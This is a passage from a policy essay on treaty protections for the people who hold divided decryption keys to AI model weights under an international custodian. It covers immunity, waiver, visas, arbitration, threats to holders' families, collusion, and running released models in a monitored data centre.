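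| Waiver | Only the governing board may waive immunity in a matter involving keys, expressly and by at least the majority needed for a release. |
| Entry | Parties issue visas and residence permits within 30 days. They may not object to a holder while a release request is pending, or freeze her assets over her work. |
| Replacement | If a holder is detained or out of contact, the custodian may cancel her share and use an alternate. She keeps her post, salary and immunity. |
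| Arbitration | Three arbitrators on permanent call give a binding decision within 72 hours. Nobody may compel disclosure in the meantime. |

Chemical weapons inspectors already have most of the protections in the first clause, and much more protection than ordinary UN officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives members of an inspection team a diplomat's inviolability, so the state they visit may not arrest them. Their papers and approved equipment are also inviolable, and they may use codes and contact headquarters throughout the visit. The annex also gives them the immunities in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, under which a diplomat need not testify as a witness.

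But inspectors have this full protection only while they are in the country, and afterwards they keep immunity only for their official acts. A state can accept this more easily for a visiting inspector than for a key-holder who lives in its capital for ten years. If she had the same protection, the police could not arrest her for driving drunk or assaulting her husband. The annex deals with suspected abuse through consultations between the state and the organization's Director-General, which a victim would find inadequate.

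Divided keys allow a better compromise. When prosecutors credibly accuse a key holder of a serious private crime, the custodian could cancel her share and then waive her immunity for that crime. The ban on questions about her work would remain. The custodian would lose much less from the arrest of someone whose share no longer works, so it could agree to a short deadline. The clause should still let police stop a crime in progress.

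The clause on nationals would meet the most resistance. Voters may ask why a fellow citizen is exempt from their criminal law, and some constitutions may forbid the exemption. The custodian could avoid the problem by employing only people who live abroad, but each of them would count towards the cap in two states. Nine expatriate holders would fill 18 places, so the custodian would need at least nine suitable states. The holders' home states could also still threaten them from a distance.

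Defining keys as archives settles the question *Wallace* left open, but a broad definition would let a company shield incriminating files from prosecutors by depositing them with the custodian. The clause should therefore cover only model weights and the means to decrypt them. Logs and minutes would remain available under the custodian's usual rules, and copies the company kept in its home country would remain subject to national law.

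Binding certification would give the director more power than the UN Secretary-General has under the Cumaraswamy opinion. The director might certify an act as official to avoid a scandal. Judge Rubin's complaint about the UN judging its own case would then be a serious objection, and the arbitrators would be the only check on the director. The clause would also have to override secrecy orders, so that a key-holder who receives a notice can always tell the director about it.

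Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General alone can waive an inspector's immunity, and the waiver must be express. Requiring a board vote instead would make the director a less useful target for threats. The size of the majority also matters, because if a waiver needed fewer votes than a release, a government that had lost the vote on a release could ask for a waiver instead and then compel the holders to decrypt. But requiring a large majority would let a minority protect a guilty colleague. On a board of nine where a waiver needs six votes, any four members could do so, which is a good reason to let a smaller majority waive immunity for private crimes.

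The entry clause borrows from the same convention, which requires its parties to issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names. A party may reject an inspector without giving a reason, and may object later with 30 days' notice. But once it knows that an inspection is coming, it cannot have a named inspector removed from the team. The custodian's version would similarly let a host object to someone it suspected of spying, but not just before a release, so the host would have to accept the suspect for longer than it liked. Countries outside the treaty could still refuse visas or impose sanctions, as the United States did to the judges of the International Criminal Court.

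Replacing a holder relies on refreshing the shares, as described earlier. If A detained holders 1 and 2, the remaining seven could produce new shares and bring in alternates, but if five holders disappeared, the other four could do neither. The alternates would have to meet the same caps, or a government could detain holders until it liked the composition of the group. There would also be false alarms, such as a holder losing her share because she went hiking without a phone. The promise to keep a detained holder in her post exists because an organization may stop trying to free someone it has replaced.

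Three-day arbitration would be a large improvement on the nine months that the International Court of Justice took in the Cumaraswamy case, but it would leave very little time to assess secret evidence. A host would also have to let three outsiders overrule its own judges in a national security case. It might refuse to sign, or sign and later ignore the result.

The treaty could make a state forfeit a deposit if it ignored an award. Patell and Guest identify a weakness in such penalties, which they call the power shift problem. A sum that looks very large today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. Losing access to future releases might be a better deterrent, unless the state expects to need no other model after the one it is seizing.

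A small country that wants the prestige of hosting the custodian might accept all eight clauses more readily than a great power would, but it would also find it harder to refuse a great power's request to raid the building.

### Families, collusion and released weights

Suppose B's security service visits the parents of holder 3 and asks about their daughter as a veiled threat. Nobody has arrested or questioned her, so the clause on inviolability does not apply. The treaty could protect her spouse and children, but B would probably not agree to exempt her parents and cousins from its laws. A divided key helps because a threat to one family can yield only one share of the key.

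Publishing the holders' names, as is done for the root zone, builds public confidence but also exposes their families to threats. If the custodian keeps the names secret, outsiders cannot check that it has respected the caps. The custodian could show the names only to a few inspectors whom all the parties trust. It could also require a delay of, say, three days before any decryption, so that a frightened holder has time to warn her colleagues privately, though a country under attack would not want to wait that long.

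A threshold scheme also can't stop five holders from cooperating in an unlawful release, for example after each has taken a bribe. The custodian could use tokens that work only with the board's signed approval, but it would then have to trust the manufacturer. It could also give its data-centre staff a second key and require both keys for every release. Five corrupt holders would then need help from the data-centre staff, but a government that wanted to block releases could obstruct either group.

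Even a lawful release may prove to be a mistake. The custodian can refresh its shares and dismiss the people responsible, but it cannot retrieve weights that a recipient has copied. It may therefore prefer to let recipients use a model without giving them the weights. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar approach to monitoring AI use, in which strong security keeps the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. The custodian could run the model in such a data centre, answer requests from the states entitled to use it, and switch it off if something went wrong.

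Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the top priorities in AI security, placing hardware that protects running models fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Until such hardware is reliable, the state hosting the data centre could seize the machines while the weights are readable, and the key shares held abroad would not prevent this.
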